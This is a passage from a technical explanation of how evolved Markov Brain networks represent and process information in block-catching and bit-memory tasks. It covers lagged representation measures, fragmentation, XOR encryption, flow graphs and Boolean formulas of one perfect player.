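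This is only one of 18 perfect networks, so it doesn't show which features evolved networks generally favour. Hintze and colleagues looked for representations of size, side and direction of drift in all their perfect players. In the Markov Brains, the hidden nodes that hold direction became fixed early in evolution. Their explanation is that a mutation in a gate directly affects only the few nodes the gate writes to, so an arrangement that works can survive many later mutations elsewhere. The networks therefore come to represent the features that a person who knows the game would expect, although a feature rarely has a dedicated node.

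### Information that is two steps old

The lagged versions of R test whether a network holds information about where the block was a moment ago instead of where it is now. In both kinds of network, Marstaller and colleagues found that $R_{t-1}$, which is lagged by one step, was larger than $R_t$, and that $R_{t-2}$ was larger still. They report that $R_{t-3}$ was smaller than $R_{t-2}$ but don't show the data. All the values they plot rose during evolution.

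They attribute the peak to processing time. One gate takes a step to carry a sensor reading into a hidden node, and a second gate takes another step to combine it with something else, so a node two gates away from the sensors reflects their readings from two steps earlier. They add that detecting the block's direction takes at least two steps, and that the agent must decide soon afterwards or it won't reach the right place in time.

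The first part of this explanation is more convincing than the part about direction. A block never changes its size or direction during a fall, so its direction two steps ago is also its direction now. A network that represents the direction should therefore get nearly the same score for it at every lag, with small differences because the lagged versions leave out the first step or two of each trial. The peak must come mostly from the two features that do change, the block's side and whether any sensor is on.

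The second of these features always has an unlagged R of zero, as explained earlier, but the present sensors don't determine whether a sensor was on two steps ago. A node that merely repeats an old sensor reading can therefore add to $R_{t-2}$ but not to $R_t$, so some of the increase from $R_t$ to $R_{t-1}$ and $R_{t-2}$ may come from the choice of this feature. Marstaller and colleagues give the lagged values only for all four features together, so we can't tell how much of the peak would remain without this one.

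Memory can also reach further back than a peak at two steps suggests. *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) describes a way to estimate the depth of an evolved agent's memory from its behaviour alone. The method finds cases where the agent takes different actions from the same state of the environment after the same recent history. It then traces back to the most recent point where the two histories differ, since the network must have retained something from at least that long ago. The deepest memory found this way reached back at least four past states, and one of the agents with this memory depth had a network of 30 neurons and 611 connections. Unlike lagged R, the method gives only a minimum, and it can't identify what the agent remembered, but it shows that the memory affected what the agent did.

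### What evolves and what the agent has to find out

According to Marstaller and colleagues, evolution produces the capacity to represent, and the agent forms the representations themselves as it observes and interacts with its surroundings.

The paper's main evidence for this is the lagged values, but there is a simpler argument. An agent has the same genome in all 80 trials, so its genome can't contain information about which block is falling in a particular trial. If every hidden and motor node starts at 0, R is zero at the start of the trial, no matter how long the network's ancestors have been evolving. Any information the network later has about that block must have come through its sensors.

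The wiring does contain another kind of information, which R doesn't measure. Blocks in this world always keep their direction and always land at step 20, and a network can evolve to rely on both facts. Because these facts are the same in every trial, they have zero entropy, and no internal state can share information with them. If an experimenter made a block reverse direction halfway down, a network that had stored the original direction might keep it and misrepresent the block, because its wiring evolved where blocks never turned.

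The distinction also matters for reading the numbers, since investigators usually calculate R over whole trials. Suppose a network takes half of each fall to work out the direction of drift and then stores it perfectly in one node. The node is 0 until then, and afterwards it is 1 for right and 0 for left. If the sensors give no help, the node is on a quarter of the time and

$$I(E_3{:}M) = H(M) - H(M|E_3) \approx 0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

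The score is low because a 0 can mean either "left" or "not yet known". Adding a second node that comes on once the direction is known would raise the combined score to 0.5 bits, the maximum when the direction is known for only half the trial. Marstaller and colleagues plot single-node values on a scale that ends at 0.4 bits. A value near the top of that scale could come from a node that encodes the feature imprecisely throughout the trial, or from one that encodes it exactly for part of the trial. Calculating R separately for each step of the fall would distinguish the two cases.

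### What four bits leave out

The world has 1,600 possible states, combining 20 horizontal positions, 20 heights, two sizes and two directions. Specifying one takes about 10.6 bits, including about 4.3 each for horizontal position and height. The four features include size and direction in full, but they reduce position to the block's side and whether the block is over a sensor, and they omit height.

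Whether a small block drifting in from the left lands on a stationary agent depends on the block's horizontal distance and its height, which determines how many steps remain. The sensors respond to a block at any height, so an agent can only know how many steps remain by counting. A network that had evolved such a counter would gain little or nothing on a measure of representation, because the number of steps taken carries almost no information about the block's size, side or direction.

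Marstaller and colleagues concede that their list of features "certainly underestimates" what one could discover, but they judge in hindsight that it captures the essential variations. But they don't compare it with a longer list, and high values for the chosen features can't rule out that the networks represent others. Hintze and colleagues say there is no obvious way to capture the whole state of the world meaningfully. They cut the list to three features that earlier experiments had convinced them an agent needs to know to solve the task.

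An investigator who measures the listed features one at a time can miss information about them. Imagine a node that is on for small blocks drifting right and for large blocks drifting left. Half of the small blocks and half of the large ones turn it on, so it carries no information about size alone, and for the same reason it carries none about direction alone. Both of its entries in the table of features and nodes would be zero. Yet an agent that has to follow small blocks and avoid large ones should move right in exactly these two cases, so the node holds a full bit of information, perhaps the most useful bit in the game. Calculating R for size and direction together would find it.

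One might try to escape the problem by putting everything into $E$. For a deterministic network that always starts in the same state, the starting condition and the time step fix the value of every node. No uncertainty about the internal states remains once $E$ is known, and so

$$R = H(M|S) - H(M|E,S) = H(M|S)$$

If the description of the world is complete, R measures all the variation in internal states that the current sensor readings don't explain. A useless flicker in a hidden node would then count as much as a stored direction. Someone must specify a feature of the world before R can distinguish the internal states that represent it.

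The same equation gives a rough check on whether a short list of features leaves anything out. The term $H(M|E,S)$ measures the variation in the internal states that neither the listed features nor the sensors explain. If it is close to zero, the list has missed little. If it is large, the network may be keeping track of distance or time, or it may have a lot of useless activity, and the value alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Investigators can calculate it from recordings they already have.

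### How much do the best players represent?

The listed features may not be all that matters, because the best block-catching networks held well under half the information these features can carry. Kirkpatrick tested how performance relates to this information using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts networks into bins by chosen properties and keeps only the best performer in each bin. One of his two properties was R, in steps of 0.2 bits up to 2 bits. The best average performance was 99.66% correct decisions, in a bin where R was between 0.8 and 1.0 bits. Three yes-or-no features can carry up to 3 bits.

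Kirkpatrick speculates that a network can have "too much representation", with so many internal models that it cannot settle on the right decision. A less dramatic possibility is that an agent doesn't need to keep size and direction separate if it can combine them into the one bit that determines which way to move, which would lower the scores. Averaging over whole trials would also lower them.

He also used a second task, in which the network must report which of two numbers is larger. It receives the first number as a set of active inputs, followed by three steps of noise, then the second number and three more steps of noise. The features are which numbers the trial uses and whether the first is larger than the second. The best average performance was 86.66%, lower than in the first task, with R between 1.0 and 1.2 bits. This result is harder to interpret because the second feature is the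 answer itself. A network that has worked out the answer but not yet reported it is credited with representing the environment even if it no longer stores either number.

Kirkpatrick also warns that these measures won't give meaningful results for a task without well-defined states of the environment. Schossau and colleagues are right that R is simple to measure in simulated worlds, since every sensor, internal state and state of the world can be inspected. Choosing the features is harder, and having complete recordings doesn't make it easier.

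### Looking for features without naming them

Some of the information in a network may not be about its environment. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) describes a simulated robot that has to remember which path it has taken through a maze of three T-shaped junctions and choose the next one. The investigators predicted the robot's path from the activity of its evolved network with accuracy well above chance on the first stretch, where four paths were still open, and above chance later, where two remained.

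The path a robot is about to take is a fact about the robot, so a list of the maze's properties would not include it. Marstaller and colleagues likewise exclude information about a network's own past states from R. The maze study therefore widens the range of things to look for, but the researchers still had to think of the path before they could test for it. Predicting the path from network activity alone also doesn't control for what the sensors show at that moment. If a robot that is going to turn left already drives closer to the left wall, a node that copies a distance sensor will predict the turn.

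Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, come closer to doing without a list. In recurrent networks that classify time series, they measure the information between inputs and outputs and use it to find the nodes that information passes through. This requires no description of the world beyond the inputs and the correct classes, but someone still has to work out what the nodes respond to. In a block-catching agent, for example, the method could show that a hidden node matters to the agent's movements without showing whether the node represents the block's size, its direction or the combination of the two that means "move right".

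## Where in the network is a feature held, and how does the information move?

The table of R values, with features as rows and nodes as columns, gives a first idea of where a network holds each feature. Hintze and colleagues treat it as a matrix, in which the entry for feature $j$ and node $i$ is

$$r_{ji} = I(E_j{:}M_i|S)$$

Hintze and colleagues suggest that a hand-designed block-catcher would probably have one node per feature and use its other nodes for the rest of the computation, so most of its matrix would be zeros. In evolved networks, one node can carry several features, and one feature can appear in several nodes. The researchers call both smearing and give a formula for each.

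The first formula takes each node in turn, compares every pair of features in it, and adds up the smaller value of each pair:

$$S_N = \sum_i \sum_{j>k} \min(r_{ji}, r_{ki})$$

Their example is a node that holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about the block's side. The smaller value in each pair is 0.2 for direction and size, 0.2 for direction and side, and 0.3 for size and side. These add up to 0.7, which is the node's contribution. A node with one bit about side and none about direction or size would contribute 0.

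The second formula takes each feature in turn and compares every pair of nodes:

$$S_C = \sum_j \sum_{i>k} \min(r_{ji}, r_{jk})$$

(The paper's prose attaches the two labels the other way round from its formulas. The labels here follow the formulas.)

Both numbers grow with the amount of information as well as with how widely it is spread. If every entry in the matrix doubles, so does the smearedness. A node with 0.1 bits about each of the three features contributes only 0.3, less than the node in the example, even though its information is spread evenly. Dividing each node's contribution by its total information would fix this, giving 1 for the even node and 0.7 for the other. The two formulas also have different scales. Three features make three pairs in each node, while ten hidden nodes make 45 pairs for each feature, so $S_C$ will usually be much larger than $S_N$. These points matter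 when comparing smearedness across kinds of network, which was the purpose of the formulas.

A more basic limitation is that each entry in the matrix describes a single node. If two nodes each hold a full copy of the block's direction, they add 1 to $S_C$. They add 0 if they hold the direction only jointly, so that neither node carries any information about it alone, even though this spreads the feature more thoroughly over the two nodes.

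### Information doesn't add up

It's tempting to read a row of the matrix like a budget, with so much of the direction in node 3 and so much in node 7. But the information in two nodes is generally not the sum of what each holds. For nodes $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a feature $Y$,

$$I(X_1X_2{:}Y) = I(X_1{:}Y) + I(X_2{:}Y) - I(X_1{:}X_2{:}Y)$$

The last term is the triple information, which is positive when the two nodes carry the same information about $Y$ and negative when they carry more information about $Y$ together than separately. Three small cases cover the range. In the first, both nodes are copies of $Y$. In the other two, the nodes are independent fair coins and $Y$ is their AND or their XOR.

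| Relation | First node alone | Second node alone | Triple information | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the AND case, if one input is 0, the output must be 0, but if it is 1, the output could be either 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore provides only 0.31 bits of information about the output, and the two amounts add up to 0.19 bits less than the inputs provide together.

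*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, by Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), examines all 16 gates with two inputs and one output. For XOR and its negation, neither input alone carries any information about the output, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami call encryption. For eight others, including AND and OR, the inputs taken separately miss 0.19 bits, which they call obfuscation. The remaining six gates depend on only one input or on neither, so nothing is missed. A Markov Brain can use any of these gates, so examining only single nodes will often miss information.

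### The smallest set of nodes that is enough

The remedy in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, by Bohm and colleagues (2022), is to measure sets of nodes instead of single ones. The investigator first chooses a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the feature's entropy that a set must account for. A set of nodes $X_S$ passes if

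$$I(X_S{:}Y) \geq \theta H(Y)$$

A set that passes is a distinct informative set if no smaller set inside it passes. Suppose nodes A and B together predict the feature, and so do A and C, but no single node does. Then {A, B} and {A, C} are both distinct informative sets, but {A, B, C} isn't, because it contains a smaller set that passes. The feature's fragmentation, $F_\theta$, is the number of nodes in its smallest distinct informative set, which is two here. If no set passes, Bohm and colleagues record a fragmentation of −1.

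The fragmentation value can depend on the threshold, as a reviewer pointed out in the published review record of *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*. In the AND case above, one node accounts for 38% of the feature's entropy, so the fragmentation is 1 for thresholds up to 0.38 and 2 for higher ones. In the XOR case, it is 2 for any threshold above zero. Calculating fragmentation at several thresholds would therefore show whether individual nodes hold part of the feature or none of it.

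The fragmentation matrix extends the feature-by-node matrix with a column for every set of nodes. Bohm and colleagues usually divide each entry by the entropy of the feature, so that 1 means perfect prediction. But their entries use ordinary mutual information rather than R, so information that a memory node only copies from a sensor still counts in full.

The full matrix includes every set of nodes, and $m$ nodes have $2^m$ sets, counting the empty one. Eight nodes have 255 non-empty sets, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about a thousand trillion. Finding the fragmentation of one feature can take much less computation than filling in the whole matrix, because the search starts with the smallest sets and stops at the first that reaches the threshold. Fifty nodes have only 1,225 pairs. If no set reaches the threshold, testing all the nodes together is enough to show this, because adding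 a node to a set never lowers its information about the feature. Bohm and colleagues write that an exhaustive search is necessary in this case. The search takes the most computation for features that only large sets of nodes can predict. Bohm and colleagues accept that the method works only for small networks with present computing power.

A second reviewer asked why anyone needed another technique when dozens already exist for finding informative groups of variables. The reviewer also noted that what Bohm and colleagues call encryption is usually called synergy, and that Beer and Williams had already analysed a version of the block task with information theory in 2015. The published paper cites such work but doesn't run any rival method on the same networks, so it doesn't show how often another method would have found the same sets. The technique does have one advantage over decomposing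 information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. It uses only standard mutual information between a set and a feature, so it avoids the dispute over how to define those parts.

### A hundred perfect memories

Bohm and colleagues first tried the method on the memory task mentioned earlier, in which a network must repeat random bits after five different delays. Each network had one sensor, eight memory nodes and five output nodes, one for each delay. Each test was a string of 33 bits, and scoring began at the ninth, which gave the network time to fill its memory. Every network took 25 tests per generation, and guessing would get half the answers right.

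Of 250 evolutionary runs, each 40,000 generations long, 100 ended with a Markov Brain that made no mistakes. The one-step delay evolved first and the eight-step delay last, and the longer delays built on circuits that had evolved for the shorter ones.

The features in this task are the five bits that the outputs should show at the next step, so the fragmentation matrix has 5 rows and 255 columns. Bohm and colleagues present four of the perfect brains in order of increasing complexity. In the first two, each bit is held in a single memory node. In the third, this is true of four bits, but nodes 2 and 7 together hold the bit for the eight-step delay. In the fourth, the bit for the five-step delay is spread across three nodes, and the other bits are held in one node each. An observer who watched only the outputs couldn't tell the four brains apart.

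Memory nodes 2 and 7 in the third brain are an example of encryption. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the output. Any two of the three have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so every pair is independent. All three together also have only 2 bits, because the output is the XOR of the two memory nodes and any two of the values determine the third. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. A sender combines a message with a random key by XOR, and the result looks like noise to anyone without the key. In the network, any of the three nodes can be considered the message, the key or the coded text.

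The XOR gate hides its inputs completely only because the bits in this task are random. If node 7 were on nine times out of ten, the output would be the opposite of node 2 equally often, and node 2 alone would reveal 0.53 bits about the output. A block-catcher's sensors produce a few patterns over and over, so an XOR gate there will often hide only part of what it combines.

### A delay made by encrypting and decrypting

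A network that only has to repeat old bits has no obvious need for encryption. In the third brain, Bohm and colleagues traced the encryption to a roundabout way of delaying a bit.

Node 6 receives a stream of bits. At every step, three things happen at once. Node 2 copies the previous value of node 6. Node 7 takes the XOR of the previous values of nodes 2 and 6. The output takes the XOR of the previous values of nodes 2 and 7. If the stream in node 6 begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the nodes go through these values:

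| Step | Node 6 | Node 2 | Node 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first bit in the stream is 1. At step 2 it has moved to node 2, and node 6 holds the next bit, 0. At step 3, node 7 holds the XOR of the two bits, which is 1, and node 2 holds the second bit. At step 4, the output XORs node 7 with node 2, which cancels the second bit and recovers the first (1 XOR 0 = 1), three steps after it was in node 6. The same happens to every later bit, so the output column reads 1, 0, 0, 1, like the first four entries for node 6.

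In symbols, with $x_t$ for the bit in node 6 at step $t$ and $\oplus$ for XOR,

$$(x_t \oplus x_{t+1}) \oplus x_{t+1} = x_t$$

Each bit is first the message and then, one step later, the key for the bit before it.

The encrypted circuit doesn't save any nodes. A plain delay line, in which node 7 copied node 2 and the output copied node 7, would also have a delay of three steps. The encrypted circuit is also more vulnerable to errors. If node 2 takes the wrong value at a single step, the plain delay line gives one wrong output, but the encrypted circuit gives two, because the wrong value reaches the output directly at the next step and through node 7 a step later. This difference doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the answers, because both circuits give the same answers in normal operation.

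Bohm and colleagues say that delays of this kind are "not rare" in their results, but they don't give a count. They also found such delays where the matrix of outputs did not show them. In the second brain, each output bit is held in a single memory node, but nodes further back encrypt and decrypt the information before it gets there. The fragmentation of the outputs shows only how the information is stored at the last step before the network uses it.

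### Drawing the flow from one step to the next

To see the earlier steps, Bohm and colleagues use the network's own nodes as the features. For every memory and output node at one step, they find the distinct informative sets among the sensor and memory nodes at the previous step, with the threshold at 1. A perfectly predictive set always exists for a deterministic network because the complete previous state determines the next one. In the memory task, nine nodes are used to predict 13, so the matrix has 13 rows and 512 columns. (The paper gives its size as 9 by 8,192, which is the result of swapping the two lists.)

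They then draw an arrow to each node from every member of its informative set. They label each arrow with the fraction of the receiving node's entropy that the sending node accounts for by itself. In the third brain, the two arrows into the encrypted output are both labeled 0, but both are necessary. If a node has only one informative set, its fragmentation is the number of arrows going into it.

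Unlike a wiring diagram, the graph omits some connections. A gate may read a node whose value never changes during the recording, or one that doesn't affect the result, and such a connection gets no arrow. The graph also doesn't show what a gate does with its inputs. Two arrows could stand for an AND, an XOR or some other rule, and the gate's table shows which.

Many neuroscientists draw similar graphs from transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one node helps to predict another beyond that other node's own past. With a memory of one step,

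$$TE_{X\to Y} = I(X_t{:}Y_{t+1}|Y_t)$$

This method measures flow from one source at a time, so it misses encrypted flow. When a node is the XOR of two random inputs, the transfer entropy from each input is zero, and a graph built from these values would have no arrows into that node. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also discuss a second error, from the 2015 critique by James and colleagues. If a node's next value is the XOR of its own present value and one random input, transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to the input and nothing to the node's own memory, although both matter equally. The toy circuit that fires on every second detection has this wiring. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* acknowledges the problem with XOR but still uses transfer entropy because, properly applied, it can in principle characterize the flow in such networks.

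*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2026), the most recent theory, treats these errors as a sign that "information flow" covers several things, and it separates three. Flow from X to Y is intrinsic when X's past alone predicts Y in a way that Y's own past doesn't, as when Y copies X. It is shared when either past would predict Y, and synergistic when only the two pasts together do. Transfer entropy combines the intrinsic and synergistic kinds, while an older measure, time-delayed mutual information, combines the intrinsic and shared kinds. To isolate the intrinsic part, the paper uses intrinsic mutual information, which, as described earlier, is the lowest result obtained by blurring a third variable in every possible way.

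Even this scheme would miss the encrypted output in the memory task if it were applied one pair at a time, because the third variable is normally the receiving node's own past, and the output's past isn't the key. If one uses the past of node 7 instead, the flow from node 2 to the output is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that in a system with more than two parts the third variable should strictly include every part except the source, and that they use the receiver's past alone as a simplification. Searching through all sets avoids having to guess where the key is, but it requires checking $2^m$ sets.

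### Perfect players with incomplete information

The second test was the harder block-catching task, in which the agent must catch all blocks of size two and those of size three that drift right, and avoid blocks of size three that drift left and all blocks of size four. It needs information about direction as well as size, at least for blocks of size three. Bohm and colleagues ran 250 populations for 20,000 generations and tested each agent on 120 falls, with 20 starting positions for each of the six combinations of size and direction.

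For the fragmentation matrix, they listed ten features of the world that seemed useful to know: whether to catch the block, which way it drifts, whether it is size one, two, three or four, and four combinations such as "drifting left and to be caught". No block of size one ever falls, so that row should be empty and serves as a check. They calculated the matrix once for whole falls and once for only the last quarter of each fall.

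The agent needs time to observe the block, so its memory nodes should not be expected to predict the features perfectly throughout a fall. But the agents' movements suggest that they had mostly decided what to do by the last quarter. If a network keeps track of the features its decision depends on, some set of its memory nodes should predict them by then. In all three perfect players that Bohm and colleagues present, the information about features rose late in the fall. In one, a single memory node came to predict the direction. Even so, many of the features were never perfectly predictable, even from all eight memory nodes together.

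The memory nodes did not contain the information at all. It could not have been encrypted among them, because the complete set of nodes would have revealed it.

Bohm and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the agent stores information in its own position and later reads its sensors instead of consulting a memory. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, evolved robots to navigate a maze with two T-shaped junctions, where they had to act on information after a delay. The robots always came to rely on storing information this way, in their relation to their surroundings, and later used it to steer.

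The other explanation is that the network identifies the type of block that is falling, commits to an action, and then overwrites the information it used to select that action.

There is enough detail on the simplest of the three players to draw a conclusion that the paper doesn't. As described earlier, this agent's sensors are all off late in a block's fall unless the block is size three and drifting right. The agent keeps size-two blocks exactly above its blind gap, so it can't use its sensors to determine whether it is catching a small block or avoiding a large one. The flow graph for this period also has no arrows from any sensor, so the network isn't using input from the world. The explanation that fits this agent is that it forgets, and its memory seems to hold only which way to move, in a single node that sets the motors.

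The agent's position nevertheless replaces some of the memory it would otherwise need. A block of size two fits the gap exactly and keeps drifting sideways, so the agent can keep it in the gap for a quarter of the fall only by moving with it. Moving together keeps their relative position fixed, and that position determines whether the agent catches the block. Once the agent is in the right place, it no longer needs information about the block's size or its own earlier decision, only about which direction to keep moving.

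The other two players still used their sensors late in the fall, so they could be reading back information from their own position. The fragmentation matrix can't show whether they do, because its columns contain only memory nodes. Adding the sensors to the sets would help. If a sensor and a memory node together predicted the block's size when the memory nodes alone didn't, the information would still be available to the network. If no set predicted the size, the agent would have forgotten it.

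### Simpler graphs and undecided arrows

The flow graphs also changed during the fall. Over a whole fall, the simplest player used all four sensors and two memory nodes, the second used three sensors and six memory nodes, and the third used all eight memory nodes, with information taking up to five steps to reach the motors. In the last quarter of the fall, all three graphs were simpler. In the third player, signals went from sensors to motors directly or through a single node, and a loop between two memory nodes had become a one-way connection.

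Bohm and colleagues stress that the network uses the same wiring differently as the block falls. Early in the fall, it has to combine sensor readings from several steps to identify the block. Later it mostly carries out a decision. They compare this with learning a piece on the piano, where complicated processing gradually gives way to a routine, though a fall lasts only about 30 steps and the network's connections don't change during it.

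Part of the simplification comes from how the graphs are built. Suppose a node is the AND of two others, and one of them is on throughout the last quarter. The node then copies the other input, and its informative set shrinks from two members to one. The node still depends on both inputs, though, and would turn off if the constant one did. A simple late graph therefore describes the network's behavior in situations that occur late in a fall, but shows little about what it would do in others.

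Shorter recordings also make coincidences more likely. In the last quarter, two different sets predicted the same memory node in the third player. Both included the node's own previous value and the same sensor, but the third member was another sensor in one set and another memory node in the other. These two nodes evidently carried the same information whenever it mattered, so we can't tell from the recordings which one the network was using. In these graphs, an arrow is black if its source belongs to every informative set. Red arrows are candidates, because their sources belong to only some of the sets.

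The wiring can rule out some candidates. If no gate leads from a set to the node it predicts, the set doesn't drive that node and may predict it only because it correlates with whatever does. This didn't help with the third player, because gates connected both sets to the node. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help either, since the agent is deterministic and Bohm and colleagues had already tested every starting condition. To decide between the two sets, one has to force a node to a value it wouldn't normally take or read the gate's rule.

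For the third player, Bohm and colleagues say the flow graph isn't enough to infer an algorithm, particularly because the computation changes as the block falls. This network has only eight memory nodes, the same number as the third brain in the memory task, whose encrypted delay they did reconstruct. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the memory task, each output has a known history to compare with the nodes, and the same computation repeats at every step. Neither is true of the block-catching task.

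### Complex flow is more fragile

Simple and complex networks can both play perfectly. Bohm and colleagues tested whether a network's complexity affects how well it survives mutation. They took the final network from each run, made 100 mutants of it at the same mutation rates as during evolution, and divided the mutants' average score by the original's score. They measured complexity by counting the arrows in the flow graph for whole falls.

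Among perfect block-catchers, those with more arrows lost more of their performance. This may be because a complex Markov Brain has more gates, so more of its genome matters and a random mutation is more likely to hit something important. To check this, Bohm and colleagues repeated the test with networks of weighted sums, in which the genome always specifies the same number of weights. They found the same relationship, so the number of genes can't be the whole explanation. When they included networks that played imperfectly, the trend held but was statistically weaker.

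They surmise that fragmented or encrypted information makes these networks fragile. That is plausible, but a count of arrows can't establish it, because a plain delay line also gains an arrow with each added node, without any fragmentation. A network with many arrows may be fragile just because it has many parts in use, each of which can break. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks that have the same number of active nodes but differ in whether they encrypt information.

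The result also doesn't explain why fragile networks evolve when sturdier ones can do the same job. Bohm and colleagues point to earlier work on a ratchet effect, in which an initially harmless complication becomes hard to remove once other parts depend on it. The encrypted delay could work this way. If a mutation turned one of its two XOR gates into a plain copy, the output would be wrong about half the time, so simplifying the circuit would take two changes at once. Bohm and colleagues also speculate that a large store of encrypted information might help a population adapt when its environment changes, but they haven't tested whether complex networks adapt faster.

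## How can the network's logic be read from its gates?

Flow graphs don't show the rules nodes use to combine their inputs. In a Markov Brain with deterministic gates, the genome specifies these rules in each gate's table, so they don't have to be inferred from recordings. Marstaller and colleagues used these tables to reduce one of their 18 perfect players to a set of Boolean formulas, one for each working node.

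### From wiring diagram to truth tables

Reading the network's logic can begin with a wiring diagram, which has an arrow from one node to another if some gate reads the first and writes to the second. A gate with three inputs and two outputs therefore adds at most six arrows.

Next they remove every node that no gate writes to, except the sensors, which get their values from the world. Such a node always stays at 0, so it can't carry a signal, and any gate that reads it uses only half the rows in its table. Marstaller and colleagues also give a second test, forcing a node to 0 and then to 1 to see whether fitness changes. The two tests can give different results, because forcing an unwritten node to 1 might make a gate use rows of its table that it never uses in normal play and change what the agent does.

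The third step is to list each remaining node's next value for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on. If only one gate writes to the node, that gate's table is the list. If several do, their outputs have to be combined. In the older, binary Markov Brains that Hintze and colleagues describe, the node turns on if any of those gates outputs 1. For example, if one gate writes A AND B into a node and another copies C into it, the node's next value is (A AND B) OR C. A node can therefore depend on more nodes than any single gate reads. One node in the perfect player depends on seven nodes, possibly including itself, so at least two gates must write to it, and its table has 128 rows.

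### A minimisation by hand

The last step is to turn each table into a short formula. Marstaller and colleagues used a program called Logic Friday, but small tables are easy to do by hand. Node 6 of their perfect player depends on node 4, sensor 0 and its own present value:

| Node 4 | Sensor 0 | Node 6 | Node 6 at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
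| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | either | either | 0 |

Write $n_6$ for the present value of node 6, $n_6'$ for its next value, $\lnot$ for NOT, $\land$ for AND and $\lor$ for OR. Each row that ends in 1 becomes a term that is true only in that row:

$$n_6' = (\lnot n_4 \land \lnot n_0 \land n_6) \lor (\lnot n_4 \land n_0 \land \lnot n_6) \lor (\lnot n_4 \land n_0 \land n_6)$$

Two terms that differ only in whether one node is on or off can merge, because that node makes no difference. The first and third terms differ only in $n_0$ and merge into $\lnot n_4 \land n_6$. The second and third differ only in $n_6$ and merge into $\lnot n_4 \land n_0$. (A term can take part in more than one merger.) Both results contain $\lnot n_4$, so

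$$n_6' = \lnot n_4 \land (n_0 \lor n_6)$$

which is the published formula. It describes a latch. Sensor 0 switches the node on, the node then keeps itself on, and node 4 switches it off. If sensor 0 and node 4 are on together, node 4 wins.

XOR doesn't simplify this way. The two rows that make $A$ XOR $B$ true are $A \land \lnot B$ and $\lnot A \land B$, which differ in both inputs and so can't merge. An XOR of four inputs needs eight terms with four inputs each. A network that uses XOR a lot will therefore look complicated when its logic is written in AND, OR and NOT, even if its gates are simple.

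### The formulas of a perfect player

These are the formulas that Marstaller and colleagues obtained for the whole network:

| Node | Value at the next step |
|---|---|
| 4 | $(\lnot n_2 \land \lnot n_5) \lor (n_2 \land n_6)$ |
| 5 | $(\lnot n_2 \land n_{10} \land \lnot n_{12}) \lor (\lnot n_{10} \land \lnot n_{12} \land \lnot n_{14}) \lor (\lnot n_2 \land n_{10} \land n_{12} \land \lnot n_{14})$ |
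| 6 | $\lnot n_4 \land (n_0 \lor n_6)$ |
| 7 | $(n_2 \land \lnot n_{12}) \lor (\lnot n_{10} \land n_{12} \land n_{14})$ |
| 10 | $(n_2 \land n_6) \lor (\lnot n_2 \land n_{10} \land \lnot n_{14}) \lor (n_{10} \land n_{12} \land \lnot n_{14}) \lor (n_2 \land n_{14}) \lor (n_3 \land \lnot n_7 \land \lnot n_{10} \land n_{12} \land n_{14})$ |
| 12 | $(\lnot n_1 \land \lnot n_7) \lor (\lnot n_3 \land n_7) \lor (n_3 \land \lnot n_7)$ |
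| 14 | $(n_2 \land n_{10} \land n_{14}) \lor (n_2 \land \lnot n_{10} \land \lnot n_{12}) \lor (\lnot n_2 \land n_{10} \land n_{12})$ |
| 15 | $(n_3 \land \lnot n_7) \lor (\lnot n_0 \land n_6) \lor (n_4 \land n_6) \lor (n_0 \land \lnot n_4 \land \lnot n_6)$ |

The nodes are unlabeled, but their roles are easy to infer. Nodes 0 to 3 have no formulas of their own but appear in those of other nodes, so they must be the four sensors. Nodes 4 to 13 are the ten hidden nodes, of which 8, 9, 11 and 13 don't appear at all and are inert. That leaves nodes 14 and 15 as the motors. Node 14 appears in four of the formulas, including its own, so the network uses one of its motors as memory and can sense part of its own movement.

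The list could be slightly shorter. The third term for node 5 doesn't need the condition that node 12 is on, because the first term already covers the case where node 12 is off. The formula for node 12 has an equally short alternative, with $\lnot n_1 \land \lnot n_3$ as its first term.

Some of the formulas become much clearer in other words, although the interpretations that follow are not from the paper. Node 4 is a switch: it copies node 6 when sensor 2 is on and takes the opposite of node 5 when sensor 2 is off. The second and third terms for node 12 are just $n_3$ XOR $n_7$. The formula for node 15 contains a less obvious XOR, since its last three terms amount to

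$$n_6 \text{ XOR } (n_0 \land \lnot n_4)$$

The expression in brackets is the signal that sets the latch in node 6. The motor therefore fires if the latch is on or is being set, but not both. It also fires whenever $n_3 \land \lnot n_7$ is true.

The wiring is also lopsided. Sensor 2 appears in five formulas, sensor 3 in three, sensor 0 in two and sensor 1 in one. A human designer would probably give the agent two mirror-image halves, because left and right are equivalent in the game.

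### Following a block through the formulas

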